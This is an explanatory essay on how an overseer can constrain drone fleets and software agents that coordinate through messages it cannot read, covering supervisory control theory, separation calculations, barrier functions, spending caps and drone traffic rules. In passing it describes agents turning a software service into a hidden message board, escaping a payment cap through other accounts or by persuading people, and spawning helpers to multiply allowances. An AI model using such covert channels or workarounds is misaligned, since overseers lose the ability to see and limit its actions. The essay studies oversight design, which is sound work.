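Information rules can also fail when a program's range of behaviour is narrowed, a change that cannot break a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it obeys a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second version that always outputs the secret does nothing the first could not do, yet it reveals the secret. A drone firm could likewise restrict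 its software to some of the approved behaviours and begin to leak its plans.

The practical alternative is to replace the information rule with a stricter safety property. Schneider points out that monitors advertised as preventing information flow do this. "No radio contact between the fleets" would be such a rule if the authority could detect the signals, but it would also stop the messages that keep the drones apart. A ban on sending also works only if the people who write it have identified every way to send, and Schneider warns that some ways may be hidden deep in the system. For example, OpenAI's agents turned a service for distributing software into a message board, and few people would have listed that service as a way to send messages.

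### An overseer that sees only part of a run

Unlike Schneider's monitor, which sees every step that matters to its rule, the drone authority sees only positions. Control engineers study this situation using Ramadge and Wonham's framework of supervisory control. A *supervisor* observes events in a system and decides, after each one, which further events to permit. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) shows when a supervisor can enforce a rule despite being unable to see some events.

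Suppose a corridor between two tall buildings is wide enough for only one drone. Drones 7 and 22 both need to pass, and they agree by hidden message which goes first. The authority sees each drone enter and leave. It can refuse entry to either, but it cannot see or prevent the agreement, and it cannot prevent a drone from leaving.

*m7* stands for an agreement that drone 7 goes first, and *m22* for an agreement that drone 22 goes first. *in7* and *out7* stand for drone 7 entering and leaving, and *in22* and *out22* for drone 22 entering and leaving. A history is a sequence of these events, such as *m7 in7 out7 in22 out22*.

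| Symbol | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| L | All histories the system can produce, finished or not | One agreement, after which the drones enter and leave in any order, or overlap |
| Lm | The finished histories | Both drones have passed through |
| K | The finished histories that the rule permits | Depends on the rule |
| pr(K) | Every beginning of a history in K, including the complete histories | The drones have kept to the rule so far |
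| P(s) | What is left of history s once the invisible events are deleted | *m7* and *m22* disappear |

*Controllability* means that events the supervisor cannot prevent never turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. In symbols, for every history s in pr(K) and every event u that the supervisor cannot prevent, if su (s followed by u) is in L, then su is in pr(K).

A rule can fail this test for purely physical reasons. If drone 22 is 5 metres from the entrance and flying at 15 metres per second, the authority cannot prevent it from entering. The rule "one drone at a time" is then uncontrollable if drone 7 is still inside. The authority can restore control by making drones wait at a line far enough back that they still have room to stop.

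*Observability* means that the supervisor never has to treat two histories differently when they look the same to it. If the rule permits an event that the supervisor can prevent after one history, it must also permit that event after any other permitted history that looks the same, provided the event can happen there. Formally, for all s and s′ in pr(K) with P(s) = P(s′), and every event c that the supervisor can prevent, if sc is in pr(K) and s′c is in L, then s′c must also be in pr(K).

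The existence theorem joins the two conditions. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, restate it, and Tripakis and Rudie, in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, give a version for several supervisors. For a single supervisor and a rule that permits at least one finished history, a supervisor can hold the system to exactly K, without ever leaving it stuck, if and only if three conditions hold:

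- K is controllable.
- K is observable.
- K = pr(K) ∩ Lm, which means that a finished history counts as permitted whenever it is also the beginning of a permitted one.

The third condition is a technical one, and both of the rules below meet it.

### Two rules for the corridor

The authority might adopt the rule "one at a time, and the agreed drone goes first" or the rule "one at a time, and the lower number goes first". Before either drone has entered, the position reports are the same whatever the drones have agreed.

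| Hidden agreement | What the authority sees | Order needed under "agreed drone first" | Order needed under "lower number first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 7 goes first | Both drones waiting | Admit 7, hold 22 | Admit 7, hold 22 |
| Drone 22 goes first | Both drones waiting | Admit 22, hold 7 | Admit 7, hold 22 |

"Agreed drone first" fails observability. Let s = *m7* and s′ = *m22*. The authority sees neither message, so both histories look empty to it. The rule permits *in7* after *m7* but forbids it after *m22*, although drone 7 is physically able to enter in both cases. The authority would therefore have to admit drone 7 in one case and hold it in the other, on identical evidence. By the theorem, no supervisor can enforce this rule, however sophisticated its software.

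The authority can enforce the rule "lower number first" without seeing the messages. It admits drone 7, holds drone 22 until drone 7 has left, and then admits drone 22. Each decision depends only on entries and exits that the authority can see, so histories that look the same to it always require the same decision. The authority cannot prevent agreements or exits, but these never break the rule.

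Under the second rule, drone 22 must wait even if it carries urgent medicine and drone 7 has agreed to give way. The authority could drop the fixed order and require only that the drones pass one at a time. It could also check this rule without seeing the messages, and the drones could follow their private agreement. But both drones might still enter between two position reports, so the authority would have to hold each drone at the line until it gives permission.

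Alternatively, the authority could require the drone with priority to signal this by climbing to a higher waiting position. It could then observe whether the higher drone goes first, but it couldn't tell whether that was the drone the two had agreed on.

### Choosing a replacement for a rule that fails

If a rule is not observable, an overseer would look for a stricter rule that can be enforced. Cai and colleagues explain that there may be no single least restrictive choice, because combining two observable rules can produce one that is not observable.

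Suppose the drones can swap landing pads by hidden message, and a drone that descends immediately after a swap may meet another drone heading for the same pad. The authority could have the firms switch off swapping and allow immediate descents, or it could leave swapping on and make every drone wait until its pad is visibly empty. Either rule works, but if the authority allowed both swaps and immediate descents, it could not tell which descents were dangerous. Each rule forbids something the other allows, so the authority has to decide whether swaps or quick landings matter more to the town.

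A stricter condition, *normality*, avoids this problem. A rule is normal if the overseer can always tell from what it sees whether a history is permitted. Formally, K = P⁻¹(P(K)) ∩ Lm, where P⁻¹ collects every history that would have looked the same, and the same requirement applies to unfinished histories. "Lower number first" is normal. Any rule contains a largest normal rule that can also be controlled, though it may permit nothing. But normality does not let the overseer prevent events it cannot see, so the overseer could not switch off swaps. Cai and colleagues propose an intermediate condition, *relative observability*, which also guarantees a largest version. In their guideway and automated-vehicle examples, it allowed more behaviour than normality did.

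A single overseer can test a proposed rule with fairly little computation. According to lecture notes by Schmidt, the work grows with the square of the number of states in the model of the rule, multiplied by the number of states in the model of the system. But those numbers can be very large. If each of the 40 drones can be in just ten states, the fleets together can be in 10⁴⁰. Overseers therefore have good reason to write limits for one corridor or one pair of drones at a time.

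### Several overseers with partial views

Suppose two authorities share the job, one recording drones that enter the corridor from the north and the other recording those that enter from the south, and their clocks do not agree. If each records one entry, they cannot tell which drone entered first, even after pooling their records. *Distributed Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2004) uses an abstract version of this example, in which two observers each see one of two events and a rule depends on the order of the events.

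The failure is easy to spot there, but no general method can detect it in every case. An overseer might want a program that takes finite descriptions of the system and the rule and reports whether the pooled records will always be enough to tell good runs from bad. Such a program exists for one observer, but Tripakis proved in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (2001) that none can exist for two or more. The problem is then *undecidable*, which means that any program written to solve it will give a wrong answer or no answer in some cases. He showed that a related problem of controlling a system from several points is also undecidable. In *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved that two conditions used in dividing supervision among modules are undecidable. Their proofs need only five kinds of event, so such results can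 hold even for small systems.

An engineer may still be able to settle the question for a particular corridor, and general methods exist for some narrower questions. One such question is whether, for every event that must be blocked, at least one overseer with the power to block it can tell from its own view that it should do so. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) shows that a program can always determine this, but the computation is probably impractical for large systems.

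Tripakis and Rudie propose a different condition: for every run, at least one observer must be able to tell alone whether the run was good or bad. A program can also check this condition, but it is strict. For example, one authority might count drones entering a corridor while another counts drones leaving. If more leave than entered, an unregistered drone has joined them. Comparing the two totals would reveal this, but neither authority could be sure from its own count.

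Pooling observations during the run, instead of after it, helps further. Cabasino, Giua and colleagues study observers who report to a coordinator, and show how to calculate when the observers must synchronise so that the coordinator detects a breach immediately. The town already has the simplest arrangement, in which a single body receives every position.

### Agents with no known finite model

Supervisory control assumes that someone can write a finite-state description, L, of everything the system can do. Nobody can do this usefully for an agent built on a large language model, or for two fleets whose software changes every week. If the theory needed a model of how the agents think and bargain, it would be of little use to an outside overseer.

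A limit on measured outputs, such as "never closer than 150 metres", requires much less of L, which has to describe only how the drones can move: their top speed, how sharply they brake and turn, and how long they take to respond to an order. The overseer can include every movement that physics allows, even those the software would never choose. If its orders keep all of these possible histories within a safety property, they also keep the real ones within it, which are among them. Tripakis considers an extreme version, in which the observers have a model of the requirement but none of the system. The question that is undecidable in general is then decidable, even with several observers. The pooled records are enough if every breach would be evident to someone who saw all the observers' events in order, and if the rule never depends on the order of events that no single observer sees together.

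This reply protects only against bad events. It does not preserve the theorem's guarantee that the system will never get stuck, because that depends on what the agents choose to do. All 40 drones could keep perfect separation while hovering outside the corridor, each giving way to the others, until their batteries ran low.

It is also weaker for software agents. The overseer models an interface, the set of requests that a service accepts, instead of physics. A payment service can refuse any transfer that would take an agent above a daily limit, and the service's owner doesn't need to know anything about the agent's reasoning or messages. But while a drone has to move through the air to reach a place, an agent may find a way to spend money without using that service. If it opens an account elsewhere or persuades a person to pay, the limit still holds at the payment service but no longer restrains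 the agent.

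## Calculating separation and other operating limits

A *separation minimum* is the smallest distance or time gap that a rule allows between two agents. The drone authority can enforce one using only the drones' positions, but must first choose its size. A minimum that is too small means one late reaction can cause a collision, while one that is too large keeps drones on the ground unnecessarily. The right size depends on how far the authority can count on the drones to help each other, and they arrange that help in messages it cannot read.

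### Two drones flying towards each other

Suppose two drones approach head-on at the same height and avoid a collision by moving sideways. They must start to react while they are still at least this far apart:

D = v(t + m) + e

Here v is the closing speed, t is the delay before a drone begins to move aside, m is the time the manoeuvre takes, and e is the possible error in the measured distance. If a drone accelerates sideways at a constant rate a, it covers a distance L = ½am², so m = √(2L/a).

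Each drone flies at 15 metres per second, so v is 30 metres per second. Let t be 2 seconds, which allows one second for the next position report and one for detecting the danger and responding. Let a be 3 metres per second squared and e be 20 metres, and suppose the drones must pass at least 30 metres apart.

| | Both drones move aside | Only one moves aside |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance for each drone that moves (L) | 15 m | 30 m |
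| Manoeuvre time (m) | √10 ≈ 3.2 s | √20 ≈ 4.5 s |
| Distance needed (D) | about 175 m | about 214 m |

The 150 metres used in earlier examples would be too little in either case.

On a square grid, the extra 39 metres cuts the number of drones that fit at one height by a third, from about 33 per square kilometre at 175 metres to about 22 at 214 metres, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between drones. The town loses this capacity even if the two firms' drones cooperate perfectly at every meeting, because the authority cannot rely on cooperation it cannot confirm. In a single-file corridor the loss is smaller, about 18 per cent, because the number of drones there is inversely proportional to the distance itself.

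The formula also shows that an operator could recover some of that space by reducing delays or using more agile drones. Each second of delay adds 30 metres to the required separation, so one missed position report adds nearly as much as an uncooperative neighbour. If every drone could accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared, one drone moving alone would need only 175 metres.

The position error is harder to set because it changes with conditions. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) lists official accuracy figures for satellite positioning. In 99.7 per cent of cases, the error stays below 5.7 metres under the best conditions and below 30 metres under the worst normal ones. The 20 metres in the example allows about 10 for each drone. A European research project assumed up to 40 metres per drone, which would raise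 the one-sided distance from 214 metres to 274. The error can also be sideways. Two drones that appear to pass 30 metres apart may actually pass 10 metres apart, so the required miss distance has to cover the sideways error as well as the drones' size. A literature review, *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), also includes wind as a factor, since it can push an aircraft off course and make it harder to control.

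Vinogradov and colleagues calculate a smaller distance, within which two drones might already be touching without anyone knowing. It is the sum of half their combined wingspans, their two position errors and the distance both fly between reports. For two drones with one-metre wingspans and the errors and speeds above, it is 51 metres with one report a second and 24 metres with ten. They recommend at least ten reports a second. This distance is a minimum, because it leaves the drones no time to get out of the way.

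Some limits in current use come from neither calculation. Aviation authorities define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically of each other. Vinogradov and colleagues say these figures come from a 1969 US study that relied on pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses. They consider the figures far too large for two drones a metre wide. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a simulation study of small drones with poor satellite reception, uses 100 metres.

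### Why the drones need a fixed rule

The 214-metre separation protects the drones only if the second one holds its course or dodges to the opposite side from the first. If both dodge to the same side, the sideways gap between them stays at zero. Starting further apart does not help, because it only gives them longer to make the same mistake.

A fixed rule removes the problem. If each drone turns to its own right, the two move apart because they face in opposite directions. The collision-avoidance method that Vinogradov and colleagues tested also requires all drones to turn in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. According to *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026), groups often have to agree on backup manoeuvres in advance. A published rule provides that agreement, and the authority can use the drones' positions to check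 whether they follow it.

Requiring both drones to turn right is better than requiring one to give way and the other to hold its course, because it leaves some separation even if one drone fails to turn. Drones that start to react at 214 metres pass 60 metres apart if both turn and 30 metres apart if only one does. At 175 metres, those distances fall to 30 and 15 metres, and a sideways error of 20 metres could turn the 15-metre pass into a collision.

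### Following distances and vehicle platoons

On a road, the vehicle behind controls the gap between it and the vehicle ahead. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, set out to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into distances and required reactions that a car's software can follow. They called their model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

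The formula for following distance assumes that the front vehicle suddenly brakes at a rate of up to B. The rear vehicle takes a response time ρ to react and may be accelerating at up to A in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. If the rear and front vehicles travel at speeds v_r and v_f, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r ρ + ½Aρ² + (v_r + Aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

A negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear vehicle covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle in front.

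A *platoon* is a string of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. Suppose two lorries in a platoon travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). With illustrative values for the other quantities, the gap between the lorries depends heavily on what the rear lorry can assume.

| What the rear lorry can count on | ρ | A | b | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m |
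| The front lorry never brakes harder than the rear one can | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 19 m |
| The same, and a radio warning makes it brake within 0.1 s, with no acceleration before then | 0.1 s | 0 | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 2.5 m |

An overseer that cannot confirm that the warnings arrive has no basis for allowing a gap of 2.5 metres. It could allow 19 metres if it limited how hard the lorries may brake, since it can measure braking from outside. But the limit would not cover a collision, which can stop a lorry faster than any brake could. It would also require the lead lorry to keep more room ahead, because that lorry could not brake as hard.

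Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as though it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 97 metres. If regulators set B too low, a front vehicle could brake harder than the formula assumes, and the proof of safety would no longer hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the proof for following distances with theorem-proving software, under the same assumptions about how the vehicles behave.

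RSS works for many vehicles because each one can calculate its duty towards every neighbour separately and obey the strictest duty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small change could make this impossible. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. An overseer who writes separate rules for each pair of drones needs to check for the same kind of contradiction.

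*Balancing Safety and Traffic Throughput in Cooperative Vehicle Platooning* (Smith, Kim and colleagues, 2019) examined how trust in messages affects safety and traffic flow. The researchers simulated four vehicles pulling away from a traffic light, each radioing its planned speeds for the next two seconds to those behind. They varied the *trust horizon*, the part of the plan that a follower uses before it assumes that the vehicle ahead will brake as hard as it can. With a horizon of zero, followers relied on radar and could always keep the minimum gap of 6.5 metres, but large gaps opened as the platoon sped up. With full trust, the gaps settled at 9 metres and the most vehicles per hour crossed the junction, but a vehicle that braked sharply might cause a slight breach of the minimum gap.

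Smith and colleagues conclude that platoons must trust a large part of the plans to gain much. An overseer outside the platoon cannot see how far the vehicles trust each other, but it can see the gaps between them and require gaps that are safe without trust. The platoon would then lose most of its advantage over ordinary traffic. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because a vehicle can swerve as well as brake. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) derives following distances for vehicles that can do either, and proves them safe for a whole block of traffic. At high speeds, these distances are shorter than those of RSS.

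### Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

A single fixed distance ignores how fast the agents are approaching. Two drones 100 metres apart are safe if they are flying away from each other and in trouble if they are closing at 30 metres per second. A *control barrier function* combines distance and speed into one number, h, which is positive while the agents are safe and zero at the edge of danger. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, use this one for robots i and j:

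h = √(2(α_i + α_j)(d − D_s)) − v

The robots are a distance d apart and must never come closer than D_s. They approach each other at speed v and can accelerate or brake at up to α_i and α_j. The square root is the highest closing speed at which they could still stop approaching in time if both braked fully.

The rule is that h must never fall faster than γh³, where the constant γ sets how quickly the robots may approach the edge. The permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does, so robots that start in safety remain there. At every moment, a small program checks the movement the robot's main software has chosen against this rule and makes the smallest change needed to satisfy it. This is a form of runtime assurance, and it does not require any information about why the main software chose that movement.

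Wang and colleagues tried the method on wheeled robots they had programmed to collide. All the robots avoided each other and reached their goals.

For the two drones, with D_s at 30 metres, h reaches zero at 105 metres if both brake. If one drone instead treats the other as a moving obstacle that does not react, it has to cancel the whole closing speed alone by stopping and backing away, and h reaches zero at 180 metres. Adding the earlier allowances of 80 metres for delay and position error gives 185 and 260 metres. Without reliable cooperation, therefore, half as many drones fit if they avoid each other by braking, and a third fewer fit if they move sideways. An authority that cannot count on cooperation should favour manoeuvres that one drone can complete alone.

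If both robots do take part, each needs a set share of the work. In an earlier paper, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), Wang, Ames and Egerstedt divide it in proportion to each robot's maximum acceleration, α. They first write the rule for a pair as a limit, b_ij, on how strongly the two may accelerate towards each other. Robot i may use up to α_i/(α_i + α_j) of this limit and robot j the rest. If one drone can accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared and the other at up to 2, they get two thirds and one third. The shares add up to one, so the pair obeys the joint limit whenever each robot obeys its own, and neither needs information about what the other has decided.

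This division still requires each robot to know how agile its neighbour is. For robots without that information, Wang and colleagues offer another version in which each robot estimates its neighbour's abilities from how the neighbour moves. An overseer could also publish one minimum agility figure that every drone must meet.

Other researchers save computation by giving one agent in each pair the whole duty of avoiding a collision. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) proves that a group can remain free of collisions this way if a central program assigns the duties and each responsible agent is cautious enough about what its neighbour will do. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), the agents assign the duties by auction. This is efficient, but an overseer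 who could not see the bids would not know which drone was supposed to move, a problem that fixed shares avoid.

Safety rules can also bring robots to a halt. Wang and colleagues note that as robots become more crowded, they spend most of their time avoiding each other, and that several with conflicting goals can block each other completely. Their software detects these deadlocks and makes every robot shift in a consistent direction, an idea taken from traffic rules. In very dense groups, there may be no movement that satisfies the safety rules for every pair of robots at once, and the robots then make an emergency stop.

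### Agents that do not share their intentions

Recent research relies less on communication between agents. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) considers agents that can measure their neighbours' current state, such as position and speed, but do not know their neighbours' plans. The drone authority has much the same information. Each agent prepares a contingency plan as well as its preferred plan, so it always has a safe alternative. The paper proves that the agents will not collide, that each will always be able to find a next plan, and that they will settle at their goals. Earlier methods of this kind needed a record of the neighbours' past actions, which made it awkward for a new agent to join.

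Even here the agents share the method itself. In one of the earlier methods, two agents each stay on their own side of a plane midway between them, which protects them only if both do so. An overseer could make such a method a condition of entry, but it would protect less against the 41st drone, which belongs to neither firm.

*Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Book and Bradley, 2026) deals with messages that arrive only occasionally. Each agent calculates the region a neighbour could have reached since its last message and stays out of it. The region grows until the next message arrives. Book and Bradley prove that the agents will not collide as long as there is an upper limit on the age of the messages. In simulated chases, agents that decided for themselves when to send an update used 77.5 per cent fewer messages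 than the comparison methods, without a collision. The drone authority could apply the same principle to its own reports by requiring wider spacing around any drone that has stopped reporting.

These guarantees hold only if sensors and motors perform as specified. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* allows for chance disturbances and limits the risk for a whole group by adding up the risks for all its pairs. Suppose each pair of drones has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of breaching its safety margin, and the backup manoeuvre then works 99 times in 100. Forty drones form 780 pairs, so the chance of a collision on a given day is at most about 1 in 13,000. Eighty drones form 3,160 pairs, which raises the bound to about 1 in 3,200. Because doubling the number of drones roughly quadruples the bound, there is reason to limit how many drones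 fly as well as how close together they can fly.

### Caps for software agents

Software agents share budgets, servers and databases rather than physical space. An overseer can cap how much they spend, how many requests they send each second, how many run at once, or how much of a shared resource each holds. Stock exchanges likewise limit how far a price may move in a short time.

Suppose a group of agents must not spend more than G in total. The overseer gives each agent i its own cap, c_i, and makes sure that the caps add up to no more than G. If each agent's spending, x_i, stays within its own cap, then:

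x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n ≤ c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n ≤ G

The total therefore stays within G no matter what the agents say to each other or whether they collude. A payment service can enforce each cap without knowing what the other agents have spent.

Database engineers have used this idea, which they call *escrow*, for decades. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) gives the example of a counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. That leaves 30 units, so three copies of the database in different places can each receive 10 and use them without contacting the others. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that hand work on to other agents, and adds a record of which agent received its authority from which. Helpers have to draw on the allowance of the agent that created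 them. Otherwise, an agent could get around its cap by creating ten helpers and obtaining ten more allowances. In open environments, where one agent can pose as many, the overseer would have to attach the cap to an operator whose identity it has checked.

The drawback is that one agent may run out while another has money to spare. If agent i wants to spend d_i, separate caps hold back this much spending that a shared cap would have allowed:

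min(G, d_1 + … + d_n) − [min(d_1, c_1) + … + min(d_n, c_n)]

Suppose ten agents split a daily budget of $1,000, each capped at $100. One day two of them need $300 each and the other eight need $40 each. Together they need $920, which is within the budget, but the caps limit them to $520. That leaves $480 unspent, $400 of which the agents needed.

Transfers between agents can recover much of this. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) describes a shared budget in which a participant has to contact the others only when its own share runs out. To keep total spending within the budget, the lender must give up the amount it lends before the borrower can spend it. The payment service can enforce this order if the transfers go through it, and it receives the amounts but not the reasons for the transfers.

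An overseer might also set caps that add up to more than the system can handle, as airlines sell more tickets than they have seats, but this relies on the agents acting independently. Suppose 40 agents use a database that can handle 1,000 requests a second. Caps of 25 requests a second each would be safe. But suppose each agent is active only one second in twenty and needs to send 100 requests in that second. If the agents act independently, more than ten of them will be active together in only about three seconds in a million, so caps of 100 would cause an overload roughly once every four days. If they all respond to the same signal, or have agreed to act together, the database receives 4,000 requests in one second out of every twenty.

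An overseer who cannot see how the agents coordinate cannot tell which of these cases applies. A long record of independent behaviour is weak evidence, because the agents may start coordinating at any time. Caps of 25 keep the database safe in both cases, but the agents then use only a fifth of its capacity on average, and each burst takes four times as long. As with the drones, part of the system goes unused because outsiders cannot tell whether the agents would use it safely.

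### Who should pay for the unused capacity

By default, everyone who shares the space bears the burden of this extra separation. If one firm's drones have accurate positioning and another's may be 40 metres out, both firms must keep the larger distance whenever their drones meet. The careful firm is then limited by its neighbour's uncertainty and gains little from improving its own equipment.

Operators could instead earn space by disclosing more information. Remote ID rules in the United States and the European Union require most drones to broadcast their identity, position and speed, but not their size or the accuracy of their positioning. Vinogradov and colleagues simulated what would happen if drones broadcast those too, using eight drones that each had to cross a circle to the opposite side.

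| What the drones allow for | Median flight time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likely size, ignoring position errors | 6.7 s | Yes, with a probability of 4.3% |
| Largest likely size and error, with standard Remote ID | 11.3 s | None |
| Largest likely size, but each drone's reported error | 7.7 s | None |
| Each drone's reported size and error | 6.9 s | None |

Adding two facts to each broadcast thus recovered nearly all the lost time without revealing anything about a firm's plans or customers. In a harder test with 24 drones and an obstacle, the average time fell from 50.8 seconds to 22.2. But the drones all flew at one height in a simulator and reported their errors accurately. A firm that gained space by claiming better accuracy would have a reason to exaggerate, so the authority would need to check some reports against its own radar.

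If a firm discloses nothing, the authority could charge it for the space its drones take up. A drone that needs 214 metres uses about one and a half times the area of one that needs 175, so it could count as one and a half drones towards the firm's quota. A database owner could charge for reserved capacity whether or not the operator used it, which would encourage operators to give back capacity they did not need.

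The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a similar exchange, in which aircraft that disclose their position gain priority instead of closer spacing. Its Part 108 rule would cover drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that these drones would generally have the right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Those crewed aircraft would still have priority in the controlled airspace around busier airports, during take-off and landing at an airport or heliport, and over the most densely populated areas.

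More than half of the comments on the proposal concerned these provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Many objected that the rules would differ confusingly from place to place, and some objected to making crewed aircraft yield to drones. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the final version. There is a case for putting the burden on aircraft that nobody can detect, since a broadcast is the cheapest way to remove the uncertainty. But that burden falls on pilots who were flying there before the drones came, and who may find it hard to give way to a small drone that is difficult to see.

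The authority can measure a drone's size and accuracy, but it cannot directly check a promise that both fleets will always turn right, so the promise is harder to accept as disclosure. It could start every firm at a separation of 214 metres, use the recorded positions to count how often both drones moved correctly, and allow 175 metres after enough successful encounters. The record would apply only to the software used in those encounters, so a firm that changed its software would have to start again. The closer spacing would also reduce the margin that protects against unforeseen accidents.

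## Approving operating plans before the agents act

Separation minimums matter when two drones are about to meet. The authority can make such meetings rarer by having both firms state in advance where their drones will be and settle any overlap before takeoff, which aviation regulators call *strategic deconfliction*. Before the agents act, each firm files an *operating plan* that describes the intended activity, its bounds and its fallbacks. From the plan, the authority can learn what a drone should do next, which it cannot learn from positions alone, without needing the messages in which the drones worked it out.

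### One flight from filing to landing

The main technical standard for drone traffic is ASTM F3548-21, from the standards organisation ASTM International. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, describes it as combining information exchange with *conformance monitoring*, which means continuously comparing what agents do with their approved operating plan. Under the standard, an operator describes a flight as a set of airspace volumes, each with a start and end time. A planning service, which the operator can run itself or hire, compares those volumes with other operators' plans.

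Suppose the first firm wants drone 7 to cross the town at 10:00. Its service draws up the volumes and queries a shared index, which records which services have plans in each area but does not hold the plans. The index returns the address of the second firm's service, and the first firm's service fetches the volumes for drone 22 from there. The two plans overlap above the market square for a minute.

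Drone 22's plan was in place first, so the firm operating drone 7 has to change its own. It can delay drone 7, send it round the square or use a different height. An air ambulance would have higher priority and could displace a plan already in place, and the displaced operator would have to plan again.

To register the new plan, the first firm's service sends the index a code for the current version of every other plan in the area. If another operator has added or changed a plan in the meantime, a code will be missing or out of date, and the index will reject the registration. This prevents two firms from claiming the same space in the same second, and no central body has to approve each flight.

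However, the codes prove only that the service obtained the other plans, not that it compared them correctly. A faulty service could collect every code and still register an overlapping plan, and the index would not detect this because it has no copy of the volumes. The authority could catch such faults by collecting the plans and repeating the comparison, which for 40 drones means only 780 pairs. It could also do this after the flights. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes how the agency, NASA and industry partners field-tested authorised queries of past traffic data.

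The operator activates the plan just before take-off, and its service then compares drone 7's position with the planned volumes. If the drone leaves them, the service marks the flight as nonconforming, alerts the services with plans nearby and sends them the drone's position. If the drone cannot return to its plan, perhaps because it has lost its control link, the service marks the flight as contingent and publishes the volumes the drone may now enter, so other operators can avoid them.

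### How closely a flight must follow its plan

The standard expects drones to stay inside their volumes for at least 95 per cent of flight time, measured over many flights. If the 40 drones only just met it, an average of two would be outside at any moment. If they strayed independently of each other, at least two would be outside about 60 per cent of the time. The authority therefore still needs separation rules for drones in the air, although most of these drones would be far apart and many operators will do better than the minimum.

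An operator can conform to its plan more easily by filing larger volumes, but these leave less space for everyone else. Suppose drone 7's route is 3 kilometres long and takes 200 seconds. A single volume for the whole route, with a 10-second margin at each end, reserves 3,000 metres for 220 seconds. The operator could instead file ten volumes of 300 metres, each for the 20 seconds the drone takes to pass through plus the same margins. That reserves less than a fifth as much space and time. But a drone running 15 seconds late would be outside its plan even if it were on its route. As with separation, the authority could charge for the space an operator reserves, which would reward accurate timing.

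Plans also give competitors information about each other. If the first firm files flights over the east of the town every morning, the second can look them up and file flights over the west. The firms could divide the market this way without exchanging any other message. Letting each service see only the plans near its own flights would make this harder. An authority that keeps the filings would at least have a record of what each firm could have known.

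### Who approves the plan in Europe

European Union Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 in airspace that member states designate as "U-space". Before each flight there, a drone operator must get authorisation from a certified service provider. The request must give the drone's identity, its endurance, its planned path through space and time, and the procedure it will follow if it loses its control link. That procedure defines the drone's *fallback state*, the condition agents enter when coordination fails or an overseer intervenes.

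The provider checks the request against airspace restrictions and other flights, including those that other providers have authorised. It also sets limits on how far the drone may deviate from its plan. After approving a flight, the provider must keep checking it against new restrictions and change or withdraw the authorisation if necessary.

Among flights of equal priority, the first firm to request the space gets it. A grocery firm that plans its deliveries the night before therefore has an advantage over a restaurant service that receives orders ten minutes before take-off. A firm might also reserve space it does not expect to use. The authority could limit this by releasing the space if a drone does not take off on time, and by counting unused reservations against the firm's quota.

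The regulation requires four services in all U-space airspace and lets member states decide whether to add conformance monitoring. Operators must keep within their thresholds either way, but if a state leaves the service out, no provider has a specific duty to compare flights with their plans and warn others nearby.

### What the United States has proposed

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would govern drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and its companion, Part 146, would govern the companies that provide traffic data to drone operators. The FAA would approve the operator, the area and the data service in advance, and leave decisions about individual flights to the data services.

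A drone operator would need either a permit or a certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"). Permits are for lower-risk operations with limits on fleet size, weight and scope, and the FAA could issue them promptly. Certificates are for larger or riskier operations and involve a thorough review. In both cases, the operator must specify the boundaries of its operating area, the approximate number of daily flights, and the places for take-off, landing and loading, and must have procedures for lost communications. The FAA would consider proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

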